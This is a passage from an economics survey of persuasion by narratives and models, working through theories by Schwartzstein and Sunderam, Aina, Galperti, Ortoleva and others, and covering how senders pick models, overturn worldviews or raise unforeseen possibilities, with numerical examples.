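When a sender faces several receivers, a model that persuades one may fail with another. Schwartzstein and Sunderam introduce a second investor, Oscar, who is more optimistic than Pat. He starts with a 40% probability that the fund is good and, like Pat, invests at 50% or more. His default model is that 64% of funds have a high year whether they are good or bad, so the high return leaves him at 40% and he doesn't invest without the broker.

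The broker could persuade Oscar or Pat alone. Oscar will adopt her model only if its fit is at least 64%. She can tell him that good funds always have a high year and bad ones have one 40% of the time, which raises his belief that the fund is good to 0.4/0.64, or 62.5%. But if Pat hears this model, he adopts it too, because it has a fit of 52% for him, and it raises his belief to only 38%. To raise Pat's belief to 50%, the broker would have to tell him that no more than 25% of bad funds have high years. Such a model has a fit of at most 55% for Oscar, so he would reject it.

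She can't solve the problem by announcing both models and letting each man choose. Pat thinks most funds are bad, so a model in which bad funds often have high years explains the high return better for him. He picks Oscar's model over the one meant for him and still doesn't invest.

A public message can even lose the broker a customer. If Pat's prior were 25%, his default model would raise his belief to exactly 50%, and he would invest without any persuasion. But if he heard the model designed for Oscar, he would adopt it, his belief would fall to 45%, and he would no longer invest.

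With private messages, the broker can give each investor a different model, and both invest. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that in a case like this, with two states and two actions, a public message can persuade everyone she could have persuaded separately if the investors share either their priors or their defaults, so she needs privacy only when they differ in both. Private messages work here because the investors don't tell each other what they heard. If Oscar repeated the broker's message to Pat, Pat would again have both models to choose from.

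### Models offered before the data

So far, every sender has seen the data before proposing a model. In Aina's theory, the sender proposes models without having seen the data, but can propose as many as he likes. Aina studies this case because a politician who says that an election was rigged only after losing it is less believable than one who raised the possibility beforehand, and because a financial adviser often doesn't know what experiences a client has had.

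Her main example is an election. In a simplified version, a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain politician will be the rightful winner. Before the result, his party offers two models. Under the "honest count" model, officials will certainly report a win if he is the rightful winner, and will mistakenly report one 25% of the time if he is not. Under the "rigged count" model, officials will certainly report a loss if he is the rightful winner, and will report one 25% of the time if he is not.

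Suppose the officials report a win. The fit of the honest-count model is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.55. Under the rigged-count model they could report a win only if he was not the rightful winner, so its fit is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. The voter adopts the honest-count model, and her belief that he is the rightful winner rises to 0.4/0.55, or 73%. If they report a loss, the rigged-count model fits better, at 0.55 against 0.45, so she adopts it and her belief again rises to 73%.

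Aina calls beliefs like these Bayes-inconsistent. A receiver with one prior and one model can't have them, even if the model is false. Although the judge who misunderstood the prosecutor's investigation became too suspicious on average, a report that cleared the defendant still made her less suspicious. But this voter becomes more confident in the politician whatever the officials report, and she could work that out before the election.

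A voter who averaged the two models would not be misled. If she gives them equal weight in advance, a rightful winner and a rightful loser each have a 50% chance of a reported win, so her belief stays at 40% after the report. More generally, a Bayesian who spreads her belief over several models before the data arrive behaves as if she had a single model, their weighted average, so at least one possible observation must leave her no more confident than she was. In the previous section, averaging sometimes made Pat easier to persuade, but there the broker chose her model after seeing the return, whereas here the voter weights both models before anyone knows the result.

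### Which beliefs the sender can reach

The sender in this setting faces a limit of his own, because a model that he designs for one result may turn out to be the best-fitting one after another. Aina works out exactly which sets of posteriors he can bring about, with one posterior for each thing the receiver might observe. Her condition is that the harmonic mean of their movements must be no greater than the number of possible observations. Since the best possible fit is one divided by the movement, the condition can also be written as

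sum over all observations of (1 / movement) ≥ 1

Any one model divides a total probability of one among the possible observations, so its fits add up to one. After each observation, the receiver adopts a model that fits at least as well as that one, so the fits of the models she adopts add up to at least one. Each of those fits is at most one divided by the movement the model produces. These best possible fits must therefore also add up to at least one, which makes the condition necessary. It is also sufficient, because the sender can then give each model its best possible fit for its own observation and spread the remaining probability so thinly over the others that the receiver never adopts the model after them.

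Under this rule, the party in the election example could have done a little better than 73%. If it gives each model a fit of 0.5 for its own result, the voter's belief rises to 0.4/0.5, or 80%, whichever result is reported. If the party wants her to be certain after a reported win, the fit there can be only 0.4. The fit after a reported loss must then be 0.6, which brings her belief to 67%.

Aina proves that the sender can produce any beliefs he likes in a receiver if, and only if, the receiver's prior on every state is at least one divided by the number of possible observations. With two possible observations, only a voter who starts at exactly 50% meets this condition. With three, a voter who starts at 40% also meets it.

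The third result never has to happen. Suppose the party persuades her that a court might annul the vote, and offers her two models. If he rightfully won, officials always report a win in the first model and a loss in the second. In both models, the court annuls the vote if he did not rightfully win. Whichever result the officials report, one model gives it a probability of 40% and the other gives it a probability of zero. She adopts the model that gives it 40%, and is then certain that he rightfully won.

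When the receiver has a default model, Aina's condition holds automatically, because the fits of her default add up to one and she adopts only models that fit at least as well. Only the limit from the previous section protects her, and it applies to each observation separately. Aina shows that a sender who speaks before the data arrive can then achieve everything he could have achieved by waiting for them.

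When people have no default model, speaking early can put a persuader at a disadvantage. Aina describes a financial adviser who earns commission when clients bet on a rising market. Each client has seen either good or bad past returns, and the adviser doesn't know which. He can tell them both that success continues and that what goes down must come up. Clients who initially thought a rising market was 70% likely adopt whichever model supports that belief, and they bet everything on a rise.

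The same two models would make clients who began at 30% certain of a fall. The best the adviser can do with these clients is to bring those who saw bad returns to 100% and those who saw good returns to 43%. He expects 55% of them to have seen bad returns, so on average they put 74% of their money on a rise. If he knew what each client had seen, he could bring them all to 100%, and that difference makes data about individual customers worth paying for.

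### The same two models can divide an audience

A voter who starts at 30% instead of 40% reacts to the party's two models in the opposite way:

| Prior | Reported result | Fit of honest count | Fit of rigged count | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Win | 55% | 45% | 73% |
| 40% | Loss | 45% | 55% | 73% |
| 30% | Win | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0% |
| 30% | Loss | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% |

The second voter doubts that the politician will deserve to win, so a reported win surprises her less if the count is rigged. The two voters began ten percentage points apart, and they end up 73 points apart whatever the officials report. Aina proves that any two models which disagree about what each observation means have a threshold prior, here one third, above which receivers always become more confident and below which they always become less confident. Aina's voters interpret the evidence according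 to each model, and their priors affect only which model they choose, whereas other theories of polarization often assume that people misread evidence in favor of what they already think.

Aina looks for this pattern in the 2020 American presidential election. Donald Trump had been saying well before the vote that the count could be rigged against him, so voters had two models in advance. In late October, 85% of Republicans expected Trump to win and 73% of Democrats expected Joe Biden to. Before the election, Democrats were about 11 percentage points more likely than Republicans to trust that their own vote would be counted accurately. Afterward the gap was about 52 points, although trust among voters as a whole had hardly changed. Republicans also distrusted their own state's count much more if Trump had narrowly lost there than if he had narrowly won.

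These figures fit the theory, but Aina calls them only suggestive. Supporters of a losing candidate tend to lose trust after any election, though the gap in 2020 was unusually wide. She also says a proper test would have to separate people's choice of model from wishful thinking.

The two may be connected. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) extends the theory to receivers who want one state to be true and so give it too much weight, both when they judge how well a model fits and when they update with it. Suppose the 30% voter hopes that the politician is the rightful winner and gives that state 20% more weight than she should. After a reported win, this bias is just enough to make the honest-count model fit better, and her belief jumps from zero to 67%. If she averaged the models instead, the same bias would raise her belief only from 30% to 34%. In Qiao's laboratory experiment,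 a financial reason to prefer one state raised belief in it by about 8 percentage points among participants who chose the best-fitting model, and by almost nothing among those who averaged.

### If the sender must tell a single story

A voter might object that a party can't believe in both an honest count and a rigged one. Aina's receiver doesn't consider this, but Aina points out that different members of the party could offer the two models, which would make the contradiction harder to notice. In *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024), by contrast, the receiver treats a model as a message from a biased sender. She works out in which circumstances the sender would have chosen to send it, and considers only the models consistent with those circumstances.

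In Ispano's (2023) *The perils of a coherent narrative*, the sender must commit to one model before the news arrives. The receiver accepts any model that gets the overall frequency of each kind of news right. Knowing those frequencies didn't protect a maximally open receiver in the previous section, where the sender had already seen the data, but it matters more here because a single model has to cover all the possible news. The receiver's posteriors must average to her prior, so her belief in a given state can't rise after every kind of news.

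The receiver can be worse off when the sender has to propose a model before the news arrives than when the sender can explain the news afterward. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of being good, and news about it is accurate 75% of the time. The receiver should invest if the project has at least a 50% chance of being good, which under the true model happens only after good news. Bad news arrives 60% of the time, so a sender who wants her to invest as often as possible proposes a model in which bad news is encouraging. Good news must then be discouraging, because the chances after good and bad news have to average out to 30%. She invests only after bad news and makes the right decision 25% of the time, compared with 75% under the true model. If the sender could have waited for the news and explained it afterward, she would always have invested and been right 30% of the time.

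Ispano shows that the demand for a coherent story hurts the receiver only when bad news is more common than good, the sender can make bad news look encouraging enough, and good news really does justify investing. Otherwise the demand helps the receiver or makes no difference.

### Designing the evidence and then explaining it

One party often produces the evidence and then interprets it. A drug company may run a trial and, if the result is disappointing, explain why the trial was likely to miss the drug's benefits. *The Design and Interpretation of Information* (Ichihashi and Meng, 2021) combines Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory with Schwartzstein and Sunderam's to study such a sender. The sender publicly chooses an investigation, everyone sees the result, and the sender then offers an interpretation. The receiver adopts it if it fits the result at least as well as the true account of the investigation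 does.

Ichihashi and Meng add a rule that a positive result can never count as evidence against the claim, nor a negative one as evidence for it. Without the rule, the evidence would not limit the sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who needed to raise the judge's belief from 30% to 50%, could toss a coin. Each side comes up half the time, so whichever he got, he could then propose a model with a fit of 50% in which that side points to guilt. This would raise her belief to 60%, and she would convict every defendant. With the rule, the best he can do with a negative result is persuade the judge that it is uninformative, which returns her to her prior of 30%. She acquits at 30%, so interpreting the evidence gains him nothing and he still convicts 60% of defendants.

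Other senders do gain, and trying to gain may lead them to produce better evidence. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of working, and its maker wants doctors to be as confident in it as possible. He can run a trial that reveals whether it works. If the result is positive, he reports it as it is. If it is negative, he says the trial was bound to come out negative whether or not the treatment worked. This explanation has a fit of 100%, against 50% for the true one, so the doctors accept it and still give the treatment a 50% chance of working. Because a negative result doesn't lower their confidence, he has less reason to avoid a revealing trial.

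Ichihashi and Meng therefore separate two effects on the receiver. She loses from the distorted interpretation but may gain from a better investigation, and with two states the investigation is never less informative. Either effect can be larger. In their numerical example, a sender who could not interpret the results would choose a vaguer investigation, in which a bad result lowered the receiver's belief to some level below 50%. She does better with the revealing investigation and its dishonest explanation if that level is above 25%, because the alternative is then so vague, and worse if it is below 25%.

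Ichihashi and Meng apply the same reasoning to a health agency that wants people to wear masks. If each increase in confidence wins over fewer new people than the last, an agency that can't interpret its results does best by revealing nothing. An agency that can interpret them will run an informative study, and the public is better off on average. If each increase wins over more people than the last, the agency would reveal everything even if it couldn't interpret its results, and its interpretations only do harm. The benefit is also less certain when there are more than two possible states of the world. In a three-state example they construct, the sender deliberately runs a vaguer investigation because a vague result leaves him more room to interpret it.

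A sender who designs evidence may also have to keep receivers believing the true model. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), receivers look at past outcomes and may switch to a false model in which the sender's signals carry no information. The sender would then lose his influence over them, so he designs his signals with that risk in mind.

*News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) studies news media that supply both facts and models, and keep their audience engaged by making people feel as good as possible about the future they expect. In this setting, false narratives and biased information reinforce each other. When consumers differ, the best menu for the media includes false narratives, and it can divide people's beliefs and choices without conveying any information.

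## How can a sender overturn a worldview that rules the truth out?

The broker could never have convinced Pat of something he thought impossible, because no model can raise a prior of zero. Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, gives the example of scientists before Copernicus, who could understand the claim that the Earth goes around the Sun but were sure it was false.

That paper is an early version of the theory that Galperti published in 2019. The receiver's worldview is a prior that gives some states zero probability, and he abandons it only when evidence contradicts it. The sender thinks more states are possible, and she designs an investigation, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did. She therefore supplies facts, unlike the senders in the last two sections. She and the receiver agree on how likely each result is in each state, so nobody proposes a new likelihood function. His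 prior changes instead, because she has shown him something he thought could not happen.

### After the impossible happens

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the receiver should believe after seeing evidence they had considered impossible. A theory that allowed any belief in that case would predict very little, so Galperti considers two accounts that restrict what the receiver can believe.

One possibility is that the receiver has a ranked list of worldviews. When the first gives the evidence zero probability, he moves down to the next one that gives it some probability and updates that one with Bayes' rule. The idea comes from game theory, where David Kreps and Robert Wilson used it in 1982 to describe what a player believes after an opponent makes a move that should never have occurred.

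The other account is the "hypothesis testing" rule that Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, derived from axioms about choice. A person has several candidate priors, gives each a probability of being right, and starts with the most probable one. If that prior gave the news a probability above some threshold, she updates it as usual. Otherwise she returns to the full set of candidates, reweights them in light of the news, adopts whichever is now the most probable, and updates that. *Inertial Updating* (2023) puts the choice in a compact form. She adopts the prior with the highest value of

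initial weight × probability it gave to the news

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver chooses between models in a similar way, but she compares their fit whenever someone proposes a rival, whereas Ortoleva's decision-maker considers alternatives only after her own prior has failed.

In the working paper, Ortoleva (2010) illustrates the rule with an investor who lives through a financial crisis. Suppose she gives her preferred economic theory a 70% chance of being right and a rival theory 30%. Her theory gave the crisis a probability of 1%, which is below her threshold of 5%, and the rival gave it 10%. Multiplying each theory's chance of being right by the probability it gave the crisis yields 0.7% for hers and 3% for the rival, so she switches entirely to the rival. A Bayesian who averaged the theories would give the rival a weight of 81%.

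Suppose the probabilities were 6% and 60%. The evidence favors the rival by ten to one, as before, and the Bayesian would again give it a probability of 81%. But the investor keeps her own theory, because 6% is above her threshold. She reconsiders less readily than a Bayesian, and changes her beliefs more when she does.

A fixed threshold is awkward because the probability of the news depends on how finely one describes it. The entrepreneur's record of two failures and three successes had a probability of only 1.7% under the true model, and the probability of a long enough record will usually fall below any positive threshold under every theory.

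Ortoleva gives up the standard requirement that news should not change how someone ranks two bets whose payoffs differ only if the news is true. He instead rules out circular reactions. If learning A would make someone certain of B, learning B would make her certain of C, and learning C would make her certain of A, she must hold the same beliefs after learning any of the three. Someone who changes priors in this way can still accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that these losses are small if the changes are rare.

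Galperti's 2015 version sets the threshold at zero, so the receiver abandons his worldview only if it gives the evidence zero probability. Galperti notes that this fits the psychological finding that people read inconclusive evidence in favor of what they already think. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) observes that this rule is close to a ranked list. The two accounts are the same when there is only one fallback.

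### The lawyer and the judge

Galperti's main example in 2015 is also set in a courtroom. A lawyer wants a judge to order the defendant to compensate her client. The damage was 0, 1, 2 or 3 (in thousands or millions of dollars), and she correctly gives these amounts probabilities of 35%, 40%, 15% and 10%. The judge is sure the damage was 0 or 2, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. He wants to award the true amount, so he awards whichever amount he thinks most likely. The lawyer wants the award to be as large as possible. She must report the result of her investigation in full, and it has to produce some result whatever the damage was, so she can't stay silent when it was 1 or 3. If a result contradicts the judge's worldview, he adopts the lawyer's prior.

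In 50 of every 100 such cases, the damage really was 0 or 2, and in those the lawyer uses the prosecutor's strategy. She arranges for the same result to appear in all 15 cases with a damage of 2 and in 15 of the 35 cases with no damage. A judge who sees that result thinks 0 and 2 are equally likely, breaks the tie in the lawyer's favor and awards 2. The other 20 cases produce a different result, which clears the defendant.

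In the remaining 50 cases the truth lies outside the judge's worldview, and the lawyer can conceal it or surprise him. To conceal a damage of 1, she designs the investigation so that it gives the same result whether the damage is 1 or 2. The judge knows how the investigation works, but he is certain that the damage is never 1, so he concludes that it is 2 and awards that amount. She can conceal a damage of 3 in the same way.

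To surprise him, the lawyer needs a result that never arises when the damage is 0 or 2. He then abandons his worldview and must choose between 1 and 3. A damage of 1 is four times as common as a damage of 3, so if every case with either damage produced this result, he would award 1. She therefore has it arise in all ten cases with a damage of 3 but in only ten of the 40 with a damage of 1. He then thinks the two equally likely and awards 3.

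| True damage | Cases | Award if she never conceals | Award if she only conceals | Award if she does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 2 in 15 cases, 0 in 20 | 2 in 15 cases, 0 in 20 | 2 in 15 cases, 0 in 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 3 in 10 cases, 1 in 30 | 2 | 3 in 10 cases, 2 in 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average award | | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The lawyer loses the chance of an award of 3 if she only conceals the truth, but if she never conceals it, in 30 cases she has to admit that the damage is 1. She does best by surprising the judge in 20 cases and concealing the truth in 30. Her client then receives 1.8 on average, although the average damage is only 1.

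The investigation Galperti describes has one more possible result, which occurs when the damage is 1 and, very rarely, when it is 2. After seeing it, the lawyer is almost certain that the damage is 1, while the judge is certain that it is 2. Results like this let a sender learn more than the receiver from the same public evidence, which is useful if what she wants him to do depends on the truth. This difference in what they learn depends on the threshold being zero, because a judge with a threshold of 5% would reconsider his worldview after seeing something so improbable.

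This lawyer doesn't need the rare result, because she wants a high award whatever the truth is. The simpler investigation above reaches exactly 1.8, although Galperti says she can only get arbitrarily close to it. The same investigation would also work on the judge with a threshold of 5%, because under his worldview the result that leads him to award 2 comes up 60% of the time.

### When a surprise pays

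Galperti proves that a sender should sometimes overturn the worldview if and only if she expects to do better after some surprising result than by concealing every state that could have produced it. One can check this condition without working out the whole investigation. If the lawyer conceals the damage, she gets an award of 2 whether it was 1 or 3. If she clearly proves that it was 3, she gets 3, so the condition holds. If the judge had been sure that the damage was 0 or 3, concealment would already have got her 3, so she would have had no reason to overturn his worldview.

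She also has much more freedom to conceal than to surprise, because an investigation can always be consistent with the judge's worldview but can contradict it only when the truth lies outside it. Whatever she does, at least 50 of the 100 judges will see nothing that changes their minds.

When the receiver's choice is a matter of degree, the sender may conceal some surprising truths and reveal others. Suppose the receiver chooses a number. The sender wants it to equal the state, and the receiver wants it to be 2 higher than the state. He believes that only states from 4 to 6 are possible.

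- If the state is 7 and she reveals it, he chooses 9. If she makes him think it is 5, he chooses 7, which is exactly what she wants, so she conceals it.
- If the state is 12, the highest number she can get by concealing it is 8. Revealing it leads him to choose 14, which is closer to 12.
- If the state is 3, concealing it would lead him to choose at least 6. She reveals it, and he chooses 5.

Galperti finds that whenever the receiver's preferred number rises no more than twice as fast as the state, the sender reveals every state below the range he considers possible and those far above it. She conceals states just above that range if his bias is large enough, and she conceals more of them the larger his bias is.

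### What the judge falls back on

The lawyer decides when the judge abandons his worldview, but she has no say in what replaces it. She has far less power than the broker who could propose a prior to Pat as well as a model. If the judge's fallback made a damage of 1 eight times as likely as a damage of 3, instead of four times, the lawyer could mix only five cases of 1 with the ten cases of 3, and the average award would fall to 1.75. She also has to know his fallback in advance, although he may never have used it. This makes the theory hard to test, since an observer who doesn't know the fallback can explain almost any reaction to a surprise by assuming a suitable one.

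A receiver may also have several fallbacks. Galperti, in the online appendix to *Persuasion*, shows that an additional worldview can either hurt or help the sender, and the courtroom example can illustrate both. Suppose the judge ranks his fallbacks and, before he adopts the lawyer's prior, tries a worldview in which the damage may be 0, 1 or 2 but never 3. If a surprising result could have come from a damage of 1, he now concludes that it did. The lawyer can no longer pass off a damage of 1 as a possible 3, so she conceals all 40 cases of 1 and reveals the ten cases of 3. The average award falls to 1.7.

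If the intermediate worldview allows damage of 0, 2 or 3 but never 1, the lawyer can have all 50 cases outside the judge's original worldview produce the same surprising result. He concludes that the damage was 3 in every one of them, and the average award rises to 2.1. The lawyer gains because the judge has replaced one mistaken worldview with another that suits her better.

Under Ortoleva's rule, the judge can skip the intermediate worldview if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose he gives a weight of 50% to his original worldview, 30% to the intermediate one, which excludes a damage of 3, and 20% to the lawyer's prior. The intermediate worldview and the lawyer's prior both give a damage of 1 a probability of 40%. Her surprising result arises in a quarter of the cases with a damage of 1 and in all those with a damage of 3, so its probability is 10% under the intermediate worldview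 and 20% under her prior. Multiplying by the weights gives 3% for the intermediate worldview and 4% for her prior, so he adopts her prior and awards 3. Her average is then back at 1.8.

A small change in the evidence can also make his beliefs jump. If the result arose in slightly less than half of the cases with a damage of 1, he would still adopt the lawyer's prior and give a damage of 3 a probability of about a third. If it arose in slightly more than half, he would adopt the intermediate worldview and give a damage of 3 a probability of zero.

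### Does a narrow worldview help the sender?

The judge's more limited understanding hurts the lawyer, who would do better if he had shared her prior from the beginning. She could then design one result that arose in 10 cases each of 0, 1 and 3, and another that arose in 15 cases each of 0, 1 and 2. Breaking ties in her favor, he would award 3 after the first and 2 after the second. He would award 1 in the remaining 25 cases, for an average award of 2.05.

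The narrow judge would instead keep his worldview after the first of these results, because it is consistent with no damage, and he would award nothing. His beliefs can cover damages of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 3, but never amounts from both pairs, which rules out some of the lawyer's best results. This disadvantage shrinks when she has more to conceal. If a damage of 1 made up more than about 52% of cases, and the other amounts kept their relative proportions, she would prefer the narrow judge.

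Galperti gives an example in which a lawyer's expected payoff is 2 if the judge rules out one of two states, and 2.875 if he thinks them equally likely. She would like him to adopt her theory before he looks at the evidence, but no investigation can make this happen, because evidence contradicts his worldview only by showing that the damage was neither 0 nor 2, and by then she can't use those possibilities. Galperti suggests that an argument exposing an inconsistency in the receiver's theory might get him to change it, and notes that this would be a different kind of persuasion from designing evidence.

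The judge is slightly better off with his narrow worldview. He awards the right amount in 45 of the 100 cases, and would do so in 40 if he shared the lawyer's prior. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) studies when a mistaken worldview helps a receiver in this way. Despite the title, the receiver never changes his worldview. He knows how common each of two features is, but wrongly believes that they are unrelated.

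In one example, a company asks a consultant whether to continue a project. The company cares only about profit and the consultant only about sustainability. Of 100 such projects, 30 are both profitable and sustainable, 35 are only sustainable, 10 are only profitable and 25 are neither. The consultant recommends continuing all 65 sustainable projects and five of the 10 that are only profitable. Half of the recommended projects are profitable, which is just enough for the company to follow her advice. The company then makes the right decision for profit 60% of the time.

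A company that thinks sustainability and profitability are unrelated multiplies 65% by 40% and concludes that 26 projects are both, so it needs more convincing. The consultant has to recommend 93% of the projects that are only profitable, and the company is right 64% of the time. Senkov and Kerman show that this mistake can help the receiver only if it makes him underestimate how often his interests coincide with the sender's. If he overestimates this overlap, he is too easy to persuade, which can only hurt him.

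### Doubting the investigation

After a surprise, the judge doubts his worldview but not the investigation, whereas a real judge might decide that the lawyer's expert had made an error. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes people who dismiss a surprise as noise, and others who take it more seriously than they should. If a result becomes rarer by the same factor in every state, a Bayesian still draws the same conclusion from it, but someone who underreacts to surprises stays closer to what she believed beforehand. A result she thought impossible may therefore do little to change her worldview.

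Experience could also make the judge suspicious. Under his worldview, the result that clears the defendant should come up in 40 cases out of 100, but it comes up in 20. Galperti's judge decides only one case, but other theories let receivers compare models as they gain experience. In *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023), two co-workers, Ann and Bob, have different models of how their efforts affect what they produce. Each switches to the other's model if their results are sufficiently more likely under it than under their own. The threshold is high enough that someone whose own model is right will rarely abandon it.

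A sender may want to prevent such a switch. In *Persuasion in the Long Run*, Ko considers a seller whose product is good 30% of the time. He can use a test that passes every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones. Buyers purchase whatever passes, so he sells in 60% of periods, and half of the purchases turn out to be bad. The buyers also consider another model, in which the test passes 60% of products regardless of quality. Under that model, 70% of purchases would be bad. Each bad purchase therefore multiplies the odds of that model against the true one by 1.4, and each good purchase multiplies them by 0.6.

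If buyers switch as soon as the ratio exceeds some threshold below 1.4, a bad first purchase is enough to make them switch, and there is a 50% chance of one. They then stop buying, so they never see another product that could change their minds. In the long run, the seller makes a sale in fewer than 30% of periods on average. A patient seller therefore prefers a test that reveals the quality of every product, because it would bring him a sale in 30% of periods and he would never lose his buyers.

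The traffic authority in Ko's other main example doesn't face this danger. It checks for speeding 30% of the time, and puts up a warning sign whenever it is checking and 3/7 of the time when it isn't. Drivers who see the sign slow down, so they never find out whether anyone was checking. Drivers who see no sign speed and are not caught, as the authority's account of the signs predicts. Neither group ever has a reason to change its model, so the authority can keep using the misleading signs indefinitely.

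## What if the sender raises a possibility the receiver had never considered?

Mentioning a possibility can be enough to change the beliefs of a receiver who has never thought of it. Once a doctor names an illness the patient hadn't considered, the patient has to form some view of how likely it is. The judge in the last section was harder to persuade because he had already thought about a damage of 1 and ruled it out. He would have dismissed a mere mention of that amount, so the lawyer needed evidence.

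*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) lists discoveries that illustrate the difference between being unaware of a possibility and giving it a probability of zero. Before the early 1980s, people had no opinion about the chance of catching AIDS, because they had no conception of the disease. In the late 2000s, researchers linked American football to chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a degenerative brain disease. Someone who already knew of both the sport and the disease, but was sure that football could not cause it, was aware of the possible link and mistakenly gave it a probability of zero.

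Bets also show the difference between giving an event zero probability and being unaware of it. Someone who gives an event zero probability should accept any bet against it, however little she stands to win. Offering that bet to someone unaware of the event would make her aware of it. This also makes unawareness hard to measure, because asking someone about a possibility has the same effect.

### Keeping the old odds

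*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives the best-known rule for absorbing a new possibility. It builds the set of states from the actions a person could take and the consequences she can imagine, with each state specifying what every action would lead to. A patient choosing between two drugs, each of which will either work or fail, has four states in mind. If she learns that either drug could also make her worse, there are nine. If she instead learns of a third drug that will either work or fail, there are eight.

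Under their rule, the old states keep their relative odds. If the patient thought one of the original four states was three times as likely as another, she still does after learning that the drugs can make her worse, although both states have lost some probability to the new ones. When she hears of a third drug, each old state splits in two, depending on whether that drug works, and the probabilities of the two parts add up to that of the old state.

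When a person becomes aware of new states, she adds them and scales down the probabilities of the old ones, whereas ordinary updating removes states and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because if she later ruled out all the new states, Bayes' rule would return her to her original beliefs. Karni and Vierø derive it from the assumption that becoming aware of more states does not change how she ranks bets that depend only on the old ones.

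In a later paper, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that once a new good appeared, economists could infer nothing about a consumer's preferences from even a complete map of her old ones. He called a theory that could make no use of such information "remarkably empty." Reverse Bayesianism does use the old beliefs, but Karni and Vierø write, in a line that Chakravarty and colleagues quote, that "our theory does not predict the probability of the new events."

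Chakravarty and colleagues partly close this gap by assuming that the consequences of different actions are independent. The rule then determines the probability of every state, but only after the person has learned how likely the newly discovered consequence is. The sender may supply that probability.

### A third illness

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 60% chance that she has illness A and a 40% chance that she has illness B. She has a symptom that occurs in 10% of people with each illness. The symptom doesn't help her tell which illness she has, so her beliefs stay at 60% and 40%.

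Her doctor then raises illness C, which had never occurred to her. He says it accounts for a quarter of cases like hers and that 80% of people who have it get the symptom. If she follows reverse Bayesianism, she gives C 25% and scales down the other two in proportion, to 45% for A and 30% for B. Of 1,000 such patients, the symptom appears in 45 of the 450 with A, 30 of the 300 with B and 200 of the 250 with C, or 275 in all. Since she has the symptom, her beliefs become about 16% for A, 11% for B and 73% for C.

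She still thinks A is one and a half times as likely as B. But a symptom that was uninformative before she considered C is now strong evidence for it.

The result depends heavily on the weight she gives C at the start, which the rule leaves open:

| Weight on C before the symptom | Belief in C afterward | Belief in A afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 56% |
| 5% | 30% | 42% |
| 10% | 47% | 32% |
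| 25% | 73% | 16% |
| 50% | 89% | 7% |

The symptom multiplies the odds of C by eight, whatever probability the receiver first gives it. A sender who wants her to think C is at least as likely as not therefore needs her to start at a probability of at least one in nine. That may not be hard to achieve, since she has never thought about C before. For the same reason, she has no default model of C, so the 80% figure also comes from the sender.

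No sender could have achieved this by offering her a new model of A and B, because C had no prior probability for a model to raise. But the doctor also told her two facts about C, so her change of mind isn't only a matter of interpretation. It would be closer to pure interpretation if she had read about C years ago, with all the figures, but had not connected it with her symptom.

### When the old odds should change

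Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule of this kind can be right. Bayes' rule changes only the beliefs that new evidence bears on, but they argue that becoming aware of a new possibility replaces the whole set of possibilities, so comparisons among the old ones may no longer be sound.

Suppose the patient first thought A and B equally likely, then favored A by 60% to 40% because she had been tired, which is one and a half times as common with A as with B. The doctor now asks whether her new blood-pressure tablets might be making her tired. If the tablets tire nearly everyone who takes them, her tiredness is no longer a reason to prefer A, and the odds should go back to even. A rule that preserved the old odds would have her still favor A, even though she no longer has a reason to.

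Economists have loosened reverse Bayesianism to allow for some discoveries that also count against an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a new consequence rule out states that the person used to think possible. Their example is the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the ether that physicists believed carried light. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) divides the change in beliefs into two steps. The person first extends her old beliefs to the larger set of possibilities, then updates on what she has learned. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the second step eliminates nothing.

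Raising a well-chosen new possibility may help the sender because it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to her old beliefs and can also undermine her reasons for holding them.

### When silence pays

The sender may prefer that the receiver never thinks of a possibility. Economists used not to worry much about this, at least for facts that a seller can prove, because they expected buyers to work out what a silent seller was hiding. Suppose products have ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common, and a buyer pays whatever he expects the rating to be. If every seller kept quiet, he would pay 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 show him their ratings. He then expects a silent seller to have a 1, 2 or 3 and offers 2, so those with a 3 show theirs. That lowers his offer to 1.5, and those with a 2 show theirs too. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so the buyer can infer their rating. Economists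 call this process unraveling.

A buyer can learn from a seller's silence only if he knows that ratings exist. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), the buyer doesn't know this, so silence leaves his beliefs unchanged. In the example, he goes on paying 3 to any seller who says nothing. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 still show their ratings, but those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and get more than their products are worth.

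Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, find the same contrast among cautious players, who give some probability to every strategy their opponents could sensibly use. Such caution leads to full disclosure when everyone is aware of everything. Disclosure can fail when someone is unaware of a quality, because a cautious buyer treats a seller's silence as a bad sign only about the qualities he has in mind.

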